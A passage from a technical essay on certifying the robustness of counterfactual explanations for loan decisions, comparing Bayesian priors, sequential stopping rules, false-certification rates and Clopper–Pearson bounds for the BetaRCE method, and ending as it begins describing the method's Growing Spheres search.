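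The number of simulations needed depends heavily on how close p is to the required level. Zuliani and colleagues tested a simulated fuel-control system under several rates of sensor failure, with a required level of 0.9 and a Bayes factor threshold of 1,000. When the system's true probability was about 0.36, the algorithm rejected the claim that the system met the required level after eight simulations. When the probability was about 0.85, the algorithm needed 710 simulations to reject the claim. In two settings where the system was more reliable, it accepted the claim after 44 simulations.

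Simulation took nearly all the computing time in these tests. The longest run lasted 3,995 seconds, of which the statistical calculations took about one second. The bank would be training models instead of running simulations, so stopping early saves a lot of computing only if the models haven't been trained yet, since with a stored ensemble it only reduces the number of predictions to run.

Banks are also likely to train models in batches. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) covers tests that check the evidence after each batch, and calculates the expected sample size by weighting the sample size at each possible stopping point by the probability of stopping there. For a required level of 0.9, a bank could train 18 models and issue a certificate if all agree. Otherwise, it could train 20 more and issue the certificate if at most one of the 38 disagrees.

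A counterfactual with p = 0.98 passes at the first stage 70 percent of the time. It passes at the second stage if exactly one of the first 18 models disagrees and none of the next 20 do, which has probability 18 × 0.02 × 0.98³⁷ = 0.17. Its total chance of passing is 87 percent, and the test uses an average of 18 + 0.305 × 20 = 24 models. A fixed sample of 32 would pass it only 52 percent of the time. The saving in models shrinks when many applicants share an ensemble, because the bank has to train the second batch as soon as one case is borderline.

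A sequential rule also needs a limit, since the bank could spend months training models for a counterfactual whose p is very close to δ. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes a rule for yes/no data that stops at a Bayes factor of 3 or 1/3, or when a maximum budget runs out. Those thresholds are too weak for a certificate, but the bank should also set a maximum budget and withhold the certificate if the budget runs out before the result is decisive.

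A bank that wants to tell the applicant her chance of approval would do better to stop sampling when the estimate is precise enough. Zuliani and colleagues' second algorithm samples until an interval of fixed width around the posterior mean contains the required posterior probability. For an interval of plus or minus 0.05 and 99 percent probability, it needed 43 simulations when the estimated probability was 0.98 and 606 when it was 0.36. They compare these counts with the 8,477 simulations they give for the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which fixes the sample size in advance. This comparison overstates the advantage of their method, because the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality requires only ln(200)/(2 × 0.05²), or 1,060, simulations.

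The posterior remains valid if the bank looks at the results to decide when to stop sampling, because the likelihood is proportional to p^z × (1 − p)^(k−z) whether the bank fixed k in advance or stopped because the count looked good. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) makes the same point about posterior probabilities in general, provided the statistical model is right. However, repeated checks give a bad counterfactual more than one chance to pass, so the rate of false certification does depend on the stopping rule.

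## How much does the prior decide?

Algorithm 1 fixes the prior as the Jeffreys prior. Stępka and colleagues call this prior "noninformative", which suggests that the result depends almost entirely on the sampled models. This is true when the models are divided. If 16 of 32 models agree, the lower credible bound at α = 0.95 is about 0.36 under both the Jeffreys prior and the uniform prior, which gives all values of p equal density. The two priors give different bounds when the models are unanimous or nearly so.

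| Dissenting models out of 32 | Bound under the Jeffreys prior | Bound under the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.942 | 0.913 |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Certificates for high required levels come from the top of this table, where the prior matters most. Statisticians call this the "zero events" problem: estimating the rate of something that could happen but hasn't yet, such as a death among the patients of a surgeon who has never lost one. Here the event is a dissenting model. With no dissents, the likelihood is p^k, which rises until p reaches 1 but is almost the same at 0.99 as at 1, so the prior largely determines how the posterior probability is spread near p = 1.

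A larger sample doesn't remove the difference between priors. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, shows that when events are rare, the prior's influence on the posterior, relative to the scale of the estimate, persists at every sample size. After a long unanimous run of k models, the bound falls short of 1 by about 1.9/k under the Jeffreys prior and 3.0/k under the uniform prior. Both shortfalls shrink as k grows, but their ratio stays about the same. Certifying 0.99 takes 191 unanimous models under the Jeffreys prior and 298 under the uniform prior.

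### What each prior implies after a unanimous count

The uniform prior gives the simplest bound. After k agreements, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, 1), and the probability that p is at most x is x^(k+1). Setting this equal to 1 − α gives a lower credible bound of

(1 − α)^(1/(k+1)).

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the corresponding upper bound after zero events. With α = 0.95, the lower bound is 0.899 for 27 unanimous models and 0.902 for 28, so a required level of 0.9 needs 28 unanimous models under the uniform prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, it needs 18. A bank with 20 unanimous models could therefore issue or withhold the certificate on the same data, depending only on which prior it used.

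The ten-model difference comes entirely from the prior's second parameter, b, its notional count of dissenting models. Raising b from 1/2 to 1 while keeping a at 1/2 increases the requirement from 18 models to 28. Raising a instead leaves it at 18, because a is just added to k when the count is unanimous.

| Prior | Bound after 32 of 32 agree | Smallest unanimous k for δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the probability at p = 1, half uniform | 1 | 7 |
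| Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.955 | 14 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.942 | 18 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.913 | 28 |
| Beta(3, 2), an informative prior | 0.875 | 42 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none |

Under the Haldane prior, the posterior mean equals the observed share of agreeing models, so the prior seems a natural way to add nothing to the data. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), and the area under that curve is infinite. The posterior becomes a proper distribution once there is at least one agreement and one dissent. After unanimous agreement, the area near p = 1 is still infinite, so the posterior has no quantiles and the bank has no bound. With 31 agreements out of 32, the Haldane bound is 0.908, so one dissenting model would make certification possible when unanimous agreement would not.

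A prior close to Haldane's is no better. With a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior, one agreeing model gives a lower bound of about 0.994, because almost all of the prior's weight lies next to 0 or 1 and one agreement removes most of the weight near 0.

### Uniform or Jeffreys

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, examine the case of zero events. Kerman reports that they criticise priors with a parameter below 1, using examples in which the prior seems to affect the posterior too much. The Jeffreys prior is one of these, and its density rises without limit as p approaches 1. After a unanimous count the likelihood also peaks at 1, so the prior reinforces the most favourable reading of the data. Before the bank has drawn any models, the Jeffreys prior puts about 20 percent of its probability above 0.9, compared with 10 percent for the uniform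 prior.

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), by the same authors, adds a second argument. The Rule of Three is a widely used shortcut that puts the 95 percent upper limit for a rate at 3/n after n trials without an event. It comes from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses no prior. They find that, among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule. For 32 unanimous models, the rule gives a lower limit of 1 − 3/32 = 0.906, close to the uniform prior's 0.913 and well below the Jeffreys prior's 0.942.

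Agreement with Clopper–Pearson is a weaker recommendation than it may seem, since Brown and colleagues call that method "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on a guaranteed coverage level. They defend the Jeffreys interval because, over repeated samples and averaged over all values of p, it contains the true value almost exactly as often as it should, even when the samples are small. But they concede that its lower limit is "too large" after n successes in n trials, the case on which most high-level certificates depend, and they replace the limit there. The same replacement, applied to a 5 percent tail, would lower the bound for 32 unanimous models from 0.942 to 0.05^(1/32) = 0.911.

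Another argument for the Jeffreys prior is that what counts as "no preference between values" under a flat prior depends on the scale. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) lists this lack of invariance as the main historical criticism of flat priors. Suppose the bank cares about the chance that two successive replacement models both approve the applicant, which is p². A flat prior on p² is a Beta(2, 1) prior on p, and it lowers the number of models needed for a bound of 0.9 from 28 to 27. A flat prior on the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), is the Haldane prior, which gives no bound.

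The Jeffreys rule avoids this by deriving the prior from the experiment. It sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well one draw distinguishes nearby values of the unknown. For one sampled model this information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and its square root gives a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. Applying the rule to p² or the log odds instead of p leads to the same posterior for p. Berger and colleagues call this prior optimal from many perspectives for regular statistical models with one unknown.

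Invariance makes the rule consistent, but the rule's prior may still describe counterfactuals badly. The rule gives the same prior for a bent coin, a drug's side effects and a loan applicant's altered income, because all three experiments have two outcomes. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) argues that, for data with several categories, an "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some counts are zero. He finds similar problems with a reference prior for a single category and sees no need to depart from the uniform prior.

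Kerman's objection applies to both sides, because the uniform prior can also be too informative. Suppose one of 40 sampled models dissents. The uniform prior then gives a posterior probability of 0.73 that the true dissent rate is above the observed 1/40, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.57. Kerman proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which gives 0.51, so the observed rate is close to the posterior median. This "neutral" property cannot hold for a unanimous count, because the estimated dissent rate is then 0 and all the posterior probability lies above it. In that case the Kerman prior requires fewer models than the Jeffreys prior, and 14 suffice for 0.9.

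None of these arguments proves that either default is right, but the uniform prior is safer for a certificate because the main practical argument for the Jeffreys prior is weakest when counts are unanimous.

### Probability at exactly 1

Every Beta prior with positive parameters gives p = 1 a probability of zero. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, explain why this troubles people who certify software or test a law of nature. Under a uniform prior on the number of successes, the probability that all N trials succeed, given n successes in a row, is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which tends to zero as N grows, however large n is. An experimenter who has seen a million successes and no failures would probably not accept that limit.

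The statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose name the Jeffreys prior carries, answered with a different prior that sets aside some probability for the two extremes. If he puts a quarter at each end and spreads the rest evenly, the probability that p = 1 after k agreements is (k + 1)/(k + 3). Bernardo's version puts half the probability at p = 1 and spreads the other half evenly. A model with p = 1 is certain to agree k times, while the evenly spread part predicts k agreements with probability 1/(k + 1), so the posterior probability of p = 1 is

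(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2)/(k + 1)) = (k + 1)/(k + 2).

If 32 models all agree, the posterior probability that p = 1 is 33/34, or 0.97. Because this exceeds 0.95, the 95 percent lower credible bound is 1. If a 33rd model then dissents, p = 1 becomes impossible and the bound drops to 0.868.

The size of the point mass matters as much as its presence. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) calls the choice of this amount the crucial question. If the bank puts 1 percent at p = 1 instead of 50 percent, the same 32 agreements give a bound of 0.921. Tuyl and his co-authors, the leading advocates of the uniform prior, accept that it may need an added point mass. Their paper *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024) proposes a slightly different way to include one and derives the resulting probability that all cases are alike.

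A point mass at p = 1 suits a hypothesis that might be exactly true, such as a physical law or the absence of a bug in a well-tested program. It is hard to justify for a counterfactual checked against retrained neural networks, because the counterfactual would have to hold for every seed and every bootstrap sample. It can be reasonable when the set of admissible models is smaller. For example, if training is deterministic and the bank expects to delete one of 1,000 records, there are at most 1,000 possible replacement models, and the counterfactual may hold under all of them. But then the bank may be able to train every one and calculate p directly.

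### What the bank knows before it samples

The standard priors also ignore information that the user has. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that an analysis can't be called objective when equally respectable default priors give different results. They add that symmetric priors put half their probability on values above 0.5, which is absurd for a rare side effect.

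Their example is a new contrast agent for medical imaging, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. An assessor who expects the same rate from the new agent, and is 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.75 percent, can express this as a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior. With this prior, the upper 95 percent bound after the trial is 0.11 percent, while the Rule of Three gives 1.8 percent.

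This example also shows why a sceptic might prefer a default prior. Before any patient had received the new agent, the assessor's prior limit of 0.75 percent was already less than half the Rule of Three's limit. A bank that supplies its own prior benefits from choosing a favourable one, because it can then issue certificates with fewer models. An informative prior therefore needs evidence that someone outside the bank could check.

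Kostrzewa and Zięba found an average validity of 52 to 68 percent for the nearest counterfactuals, which is some evidence about the prior. These averages alone don't determine its shape. An average of 60 percent could come from counterfactuals that all have p = 0.6, which suggests a humped prior, or from a mixture in which p is either 0 or 1, which suggests an extreme U-shaped prior like Haldane's.

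A hump-shaped prior suits points close to the boundary better than a U-shaped one. In the earlier example, the applicant's base model has an income cut-off of £44,900. If retrained cut-offs are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of £500, p is about 0.58 at £45,000, and it passes 0.9 at roughly £45,540 and 0.99 at roughly £46,060. A method that stops just past the boundary therefore produces middling values of p, where the U-shaped Jeffreys prior has its lowest density. The Jeffreys prior would fit better if retraining hardly moved the boundary, because even a short step could then take p from near 0 to near 1.

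A bank can replace this reasoning with data by testing past counterfactuals on models it did not use to find them. If the estimated values of p had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the matching Beta distribution would be Beta(3, 2), and 32 unanimous models would support a bound of only 0.875. The bank would need 42 unanimous models to certify a bound of 0.9.

A prior with a high mean can still require more unanimous models than one with a lower mean. Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 0.9 but requires 20 unanimous models for that level, two more than the Jeffreys prior, which has a mean of 0.5. This is again because of the second parameter, which is 1 for Beta(9, 1) and 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior.

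One prior also can't describe every candidate that BetaRCE checks, because p should tend to rise as the search moves away from the boundary. A Beta(3, 2) fitted to initial counterfactuals may be too pessimistic for a candidate £2,000 further from the boundary. The bank would need a separate prior for that candidate, based on points at a similar distance.

The bank can test the priors against each other because they give different predictions. For a counterfactual chosen without consulting the ensemble, the probability that all 32 models agree is 9.9 percent under the Jeffreys prior and 3.0 percent under the uniform prior. If they do all agree, the probability that another 32 independent models will also all agree is 0.71 under the Jeffreys prior, 0.51 under the uniform prior and 0.99 under Bernardo's. Training a second ensemble and testing many such counterfactuals would help show which prior's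 predictions are closest to the observed results, although results from a shared ensemble are not independent.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against caution for its own sake. They became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound for the false-positive rate was supposedly conservative, but it made the disorder seem less likely, giving a 1.8 percent chance that she had it, compared with 5.3 percent using the posterior mean from their own prior.

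In lending, a pessimistic prior protects the applicant from a second refusal but can set her target at £47,000 when £45,500 would have been enough. The predictive probability she sees should therefore come from the bank's best prior, even if the certificate uses a more cautious one.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same shortage of failures and the same difficulty in justifying a full prior. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this purpose, and it requires only a partial prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who says only "I am 90% confident" that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors satisfy this statement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability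 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method covers all of them and reports the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the bank is willing to state only that p is at least 0.95 with probability 0.5. It wants to know the lowest posterior probability that p exceeds 0.9 after k agreements. The worst prior puts the favourable half at exactly 0.95, the point in its range where k agreements are least likely. It puts the other half at exactly 0.9, which fails the requirement but explains the agreements as well as any failing value can. The posterior odds in favour of p > 0.9 are then

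(0.5 × 0.95^k) / (0.5 × 0.9^k) = (0.95/0.9)^k.

A credibility of 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 55 unanimous models. With 32, the posterior probability is only 0.85. If the bank could justify a prior probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 for the same statement, 14 unanimous models would be enough. The method removes arbitrary details of the prior's shape, but the result still depends heavily on the stated beliefs.

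They also have to leave a gap between the favourable region and the required level. If the bank states only that p exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.5, the worst prior can put half its probability just above 0.9 and the other half at 0.9. Any set of results is then almost equally likely under both values, so no number of agreeing models will raise the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.9 much above 0.5.

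In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) present these two-point priors as cautious interpretations of the evidence, with the assessor's actual beliefs contained in the constraints, not in the priors themselves. They stress that the conservatism is "relative, not absolute", since the worst prior depends on the question. For the certificate above, the worst place for the unfavourable half of the prior is 0.9. For the probability that the next model agrees after 32 agreements, the worst place is about 0.913, which gives a probability of 0.942.

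*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives an overly optimistic result. In this example the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a bank should still redo the calculation for each quantity it reports.

### Reporting the bound under two priors

A bank that doesn't want to defend a single prior can report the bound under both defaults, along with the count. This requires computing a second quantile but no new models. For 32 unanimous models, the bounds are 0.942 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.913 under the uniform prior. Both exceed a required level of 0.9, so the choice between these priors doesn't affect the decision. At a required level of 0.93, only the Jeffreys bound passes, and the bank should sample more models before issuing a certificate. At a required level of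 0.9, only the Jeffreys bound passes for unanimous counts from 18 to 27.

A certificate that holds under both default priors may still fail for a user who expects middling values of p. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) avoids asking for a complete prior when every outcome in a sample is the same. An expert only has to judge whether certain "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors are plausible. The bank can similarly look for the prior at which its own decision changes. With 32 unanimous models and a required level of 0.9, the certificate fails under a symmetric Beta(a, a) prior once a exceeds about 1.3. The prior density at that value has only a slight hump in the middle. Someone who finds that shape plausible for a point near the decision boundary should ask for a larger ensemble. With 42 unanimous models, the certificate for 0.9 holds under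 the Jeffreys prior, the uniform prior and Beta(3, 2).

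## How often would the bound be wrong?

A bank that issues certificates at α = 0.95 can mean two things by "95 percent". The first is that, given its prior and the sampled models' results, the posterior probability that p exceeds δ is at least 0.95. The second is that any counterfactual whose true p is below δ has at most a 5 percent chance of getting a certificate, which would be a false certification. Algorithm 1 ensures the first, but it doesn't always keep the rate of false certification below 5 percent. With the smallest ensembles that the Jeffreys prior allows, the rate can be three times that.

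### Credibility and error rate

Credibility is calculated with the count of agreeing models fixed and p uncertain, whereas an error rate is calculated with p fixed and the count varying as it would if the bank drew its ensemble again. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* defines exact confidence intervals in the second way: whatever the true value, at least 1 − α of the intervals from repeated random samples would contain it.

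Suppose the values of p across many counterfactuals follow the prior, and the bank draws a new ensemble for each one. Then p is below the lower credible bound in 5 percent of all cases. This is because the bound is the 5 percent quantile of the posterior for every possible count, so p is below it in 5 percent of the cases with that count.

The error rate can be much higher than this average at particular values of p. With 32 models and the Jeffreys prior, the bound never exceeds 0.942, so it can't be too high for a counterfactual with p above 0.942. About 15 percent of the prior's probability lies in that region, so the error rate can exceed 5 percent elsewhere and still average 5 percent overall. If p is just below 0.942, the bound is too high whenever all 32 models agree, which happens with probability 0.942³², or about 15 percent.

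| True p just below | Counts that put the bound above p | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.942 | 32 | 15% |
| 0.884 | 31 or 32 | 10% |
| 0.838 | 30, 31 or 32 | 9% |

Between these values the rate rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern. Just above 0.884, for example, only a unanimous count gives a bound that is too high, and the rate is 2 percent. Wang's *Exact confidence coefficients of confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* shows that, under certain assumptions, an interval's coverage (the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value) is lowest when the true proportion equals one of the interval's possible endpoints. To find the worst case, the bank therefore needs to check only the values that its bound can take.

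### A bound that limits the error rate for every p

The bank can also construct a bound that limits the error rate directly, without a prior. For each candidate value of p, it computes the chance that at least z of the k models would agree. If this chance is below 5 percent, the bank rules the value out. The lowest value that remains is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit, L, which solves

P(at least z of k models agree, if p = L) = 1 − α.

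The solution L is the (1 − α) quantile of a Beta(z, k − z + 1) distribution, even though no prior went into it. This follows from a standard identity, used in Thulin (2013), *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. The chance that at least z of k models agree equals the probability that a Beta(z, k − z + 1) variable is at most p. We can derive the identity by giving each model a random number between 0 and 1 and counting the model as agreeing if its number is at most p. At least z models then agree exactly when the z-th smallest number is at most p, and the z-th smallest of k such numbers has a Beta(z, k − z + 1) distribution.

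Compared with the Jeffreys posterior, Beta(z + 1/2, k − z + 1/2), the Clopper–Pearson limit in effect counts half a model as dissenting rather than agreeing. Thulin also shows that the limit equals the uniform-prior bound computed after removing one agreeing model from the sample. It is therefore always below the bounds from both the Jeffreys and uniform priors.

If the bank issues a certificate only when L is at least δ, the probability of false certification is at most 5 percent. When p = δ, the chance of a count high enough to pass is at most 5 percent, and it is smaller when p is lower.

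For a unanimous count, the chance of agreement is simply p^k, so L = (1 − α)^(1/k). The bank can certify δ if δ^k is at most 1 − α, which means

k ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln δ.

With α = 0.95 and δ = 0.9, this is −2.996/−0.1054 = 28.4, so the bank needs 29 models.

| Required level δ | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 58 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 298 | 191 |

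### False certification just below the required level

The chance of a false certificate is highest when a counterfactual's p is just under δ. The next table gives this chance for a required level of 0.9, when the bank follows Algorithm 1 and chose the counterfactual without consulting the ensemble.

| Sampled models | Dissenting models allowed | False certification at p just under 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
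| 18 | 0 | 15.0% |
| 28 | 0 | 5.2% |
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 3.4% |
| 38 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 54 | 2 | 8.3% |

If the check requires all k models to agree, a decision whose true survival rate is just below 0.9 wrongly passes with a probability of about 0.9^k. With 18 models, the fewest that can certify 0.9 under the Jeffreys prior, this is about 15 percent, three times the nominal 5 percent. Requiring a higher level and training more models doesn't remove the problem. With the smallest ensembles that can certify 0.95 and 0.99, decisions just below those levels wrongly pass 14 and 15 percent of the time.

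With 32 models, the number used in the experiments by Stępka and colleagues, the check avoids this excess. At their other required level, 0.8, it allows two dissenting models, and the error rate just below that level is 3.2 percent. These low rates apply only when the check is against 0.9 or 0.8. If a bank reports the bound itself, "at least 0.942" after a unanimous count, the error rate is again up to 15 percent.

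A small ensemble's errors mostly occur when p is just below 0.9. With 18 models, the error rate falls below 5 percent once p is under about 0.847, and at p = 0.8 it is 1.8 percent. The rate therefore exceeds 5 percent only for counterfactuals with p between about 0.847 and 0.9. People given these counterfactuals face a somewhat higher risk of refusal than the bank has stated.

The table also adds a caveat to the earlier case for training 38 models instead of 32. Allowing one dissenting model lets good counterfactuals pass much more often, but it nearly triples the rate of false certification at the boundary. With 46 models, the bank can allow one dissent and keep that rate under 5 percent. A counterfactual with p = 0.98 then passes 77 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for 38 models and 52 percent for 32.

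Sequential checks need the same scrutiny. In the two-stage plan described earlier, with 18 models and then 20 more if needed, a counterfactual with p just under 0.9 passes at the first stage 15.0 percent of the time and at the second stage another 3.6 percent, for a total of 18.7 percent when summed before rounding. A safer plan starts with 32 models. If exactly one dissents, the bank trains 20 more and issues the certificate only if all 20 agree. The same counterfactual then passes 4.9 percent of the time, while one with p = 0.98 passes 75 percent of the time and needs 39 models on average.

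### What coverage studies have found

The two-sided Jeffreys interval, which Brown and colleagues recommend for samples of 40 or fewer, has good coverage on average, but its coverage dips deeply near p = 0 and p = 1. Their replacement limit for unanimous samples removes these dips. Thulin found that the dips in the unmodified interval persist in larger samples. With 250 observations, the nominal 95 percent interval's coverage falls as low as about 88 percent for p between 0.01 and 0.99.

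Statisticians disagree about how much such dips matter. In a comment on the paper by Brown and colleagues, George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also preferred a method that covers too often over one that covers too rarely. Brown and his co-authors replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so it makes sense for 95 percent to mean "approximately 95 percent". They granted that the binomial model can be an exception, and it should be one here because a computer draws the models from a distribution that the bank specified.

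A certificate for 0.95 or 0.99 concerns probabilities close to 1, which weakens another defense of average coverage. Some argue that the worst cases lie near 0 and 1, where few users need an estimate, and this may be true of an opinion poll.

Cai, one of Brown's co-authors, studied one-sided bounds in a 2005 paper. Thulin cites it for the finding that one-sided versions of the normal-approximation and Wilson intervals perform very poorly, and lists it among the works that found good properties in the Jeffreys bound. Theory also suggests that the Jeffreys bound should do well. As Malay Ghosh explained in another comment on the paper by Brown and colleagues, the Jeffreys prior is the only one whose one-sided credible bounds match their nominal error rates to a first approximation as the sample grows. For counts, this result needs an adjustment for the sawtooth jumps.

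That theory holds p fixed as the sample grows, which doesn't describe the smallest ensemble for a given level. The expected number of dissenting models is 1.8 with 18 models and p = 0.9, and 1.9 with 191 models and p = 0.99. This number barely changes, so the approximation doesn't improve with the larger sample.

Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, examined a case very close to BetaRCE's. They calculated the coverage of one-sided 95 percent bounds for samples of 30, at 999 values of p from 0.001 to 0.999. The Jeffreys bound's coverage had large downward spikes near both ends. For a lower bound, the spike near 1 reaches about 85 percent just below p = 0.938, by the unanimity calculation. The lowest coverage was 88 percent for Cai's bound, which was designed to correct for skewness, and 90.1 percent for Liu and Kott's own bound. The Clopper–Pearson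 bound's coverage never fell below 95 percent, but it was 100 percent for every p from 0.905 upwards, because the lower bound can't exceed 0.905 even when all 30 models agree.

Liu and Kott preferred Cai's bound and their own because the coverage of both stays near 95 percent for most values of p. A bank that has to guarantee a false certification rate of no more than 5 percent can't rely on either.

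Small tests of AI systems raise the same statistical problem, with questions in place of sampled models and a system's true accuracy in place of p. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, report that such tests rarely come with error bars. When error bars are given, they mostly come from the normal approximation, which at the 95 percent level takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They tested this method by simulation, drawing 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and generating 200 sets of results for each at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior performed well even in the small samples.

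The Bayesian intervals had an advantage because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same prior that the intervals assumed. Credible intervals are guaranteed to have the stated coverage on average over that prior, and their good coverage confirms this. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true accuracies concentrated around 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, which made the Bayesian intervals too wide, though the problem shrank with more data. Fixed accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 simulated datasets each, gave similar results. All these intervals were two-sided, so the results don't show how often the lower end alone is too high.

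For certificates, the normal approximation is worse than the 92.5 percent suggests. When every model agrees, the estimated standard error is zero and the lower bound is 1, so one agreeing model would be enough to certify any level. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width error bars when they applied the method to real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. With one dissent among 32 models, the one-sided normal bound is 0.969 − 1.645 × 0.031 = 0.918, which is above a required level of 0.9. The Jeffreys bound is 0.884 and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.860, so neither would allow certification. With 32 models, a bank using the normal bound would falsely certify a counterfactual with p just under 0.9 about 16 percent of the time.

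The same paper simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. An exact binomial bound therefore does not protect a bank that trains several networks on each bootstrap sample.

### What the exact bound costs

Thulin calculates how much precision users give up for guaranteed coverage. In large samples, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is farther from p than the Jeffreys bound by about 1/(2k) on average, which is 0.016 for 32 models. The difference is larger for the counts that lead to high-level certificates. It is 0.031 when all 32 models agree (0.911 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.942 for Jeffreys) and 0.024 when one dissents.

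Thulin compares two-sided intervals by the number of observations they require. For an expected width of 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson interval requires about 40 more observations than the Jeffreys interval, for any p between 0.05 and 0.95. At p = 0.05 the Clopper–Pearson interval requires 329 in total, so the coverage guarantee accounts for about an eighth of the sample.

Unanimous certificates require a larger relative increase in models. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs 55 to 61 percent more models than the Jeffreys bound at required levels of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. That is 11 extra models at 0.9 and 108 at 0.99. At eight hours per model, training them one after another adds under four days at 0.9 and 36 days at 0.99. The bank could instead keep the Jeffreys prior and raise α until the worst-case error rate is acceptable, but Thulin found that approximate intervals adjusted this way generally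 do worse than Clopper–Pearson.

### Which guarantee to ask for

Even if a bank rarely certifies inadequate counterfactuals, a large share of its certificates can be false. Suppose it checks 1,000 counterfactuals, of which 900 have p = 0.89 and 100 have p = 0.98. It certifies that p is at least 0.9 only when a counterfactual holds under all 32 sampled models. On average, about 22 of the 900 pass (0.89³² ≈ 0.024), as do 52 of the 100. About 29 percent of the certificates are therefore false, even though the bank certified only 2.4 percent of the inadequate counterfactuals.

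A bank that knew this mixture could use it as the prior. After 32 agreements, the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.9 would be 71 percent, so the bank would withhold the certificate. The Jeffreys prior would have put that probability at 99 percent, far too high for this bank. With the mixture as its prior, the bank would need 54 unanimous models to reach 95 percent. Credibility is therefore the right criterion when the bank wants to know how far to trust a certificate it has already issued and has evidence for the prior.

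A limit on the error rate that holds for every p suits a regulator who sets one rule for many banks, because the regulator doesn't know how p is distributed among each bank's counterfactuals and has reason to distrust a prior that the bank supplies. It also suits cases in which many candidates lie close to the required level, because a favourable average over the prior gives little reassurance about those candidates.

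A bank can satisfy both demands by requiring that the Clopper–Pearson limit and the credible bound under its best prior both be at least δ. When δ is 0.9, 29 unanimous models are enough under the Clopper–Pearson rule and both default priors. If evidence from past counterfactuals supports the Beta(3, 2) prior from the earlier example, the bank needs 42 models, and the false certification rate when the true survival probability is just below 0.9 falls to 1.2 percent.

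These error rates describe what would happen over many ensembles, but a bank that uses the same ensemble for all its applicants draws only one. If a given counterfactual has p just under 0.9, about one in 29 ensembles of 32 models would approve it unanimously. Such an ensemble will probably approve similar counterfactuals too, so one unlucky draw can produce false certificates for many applicants. An auditor has to train new models to discover this, because checking more applicants against the same ensemble won't reveal it.

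## Does the certificate survive a search that uses the same models?

The error rates so far apply to a counterfactual that the bank chose without using the ensemble. BetaRCE breaks this condition whenever its starting point fails the check, because it then searches for a nearby point on which the same models agree. The resulting error can be negligible or very large, depending mostly on how many features the search can change and on the shape of the models' decision boundaries.

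### How BetaRCE searches

The search in Stępka and colleagues' Algorithm 2 starts from a base counterfactual, which the bank can produce with any existing method. It then looks for the nearest point that the base model assigns to the desired class and that passes Algorithm 1. It measures distance from the base counterfactual, not from the applicant's original input. Because both conditions are pass-or-fail, they give an optimiser no gradient to follow, so BetaRCE samples points at random with Growing Spheres.

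*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) describes the original version of Growing Spheres, which samples points in widening layers around an input until it finds one in a different class. BetaRCE centres the layers on the base counterfactual and applies its own two conditions:

1. Sample n points uniformly from a ball of radius η around the base counterfactual.
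2. If any of them passes, halve η and sample again, until none passes.
3. Sample n points from the layer between η and 2η.
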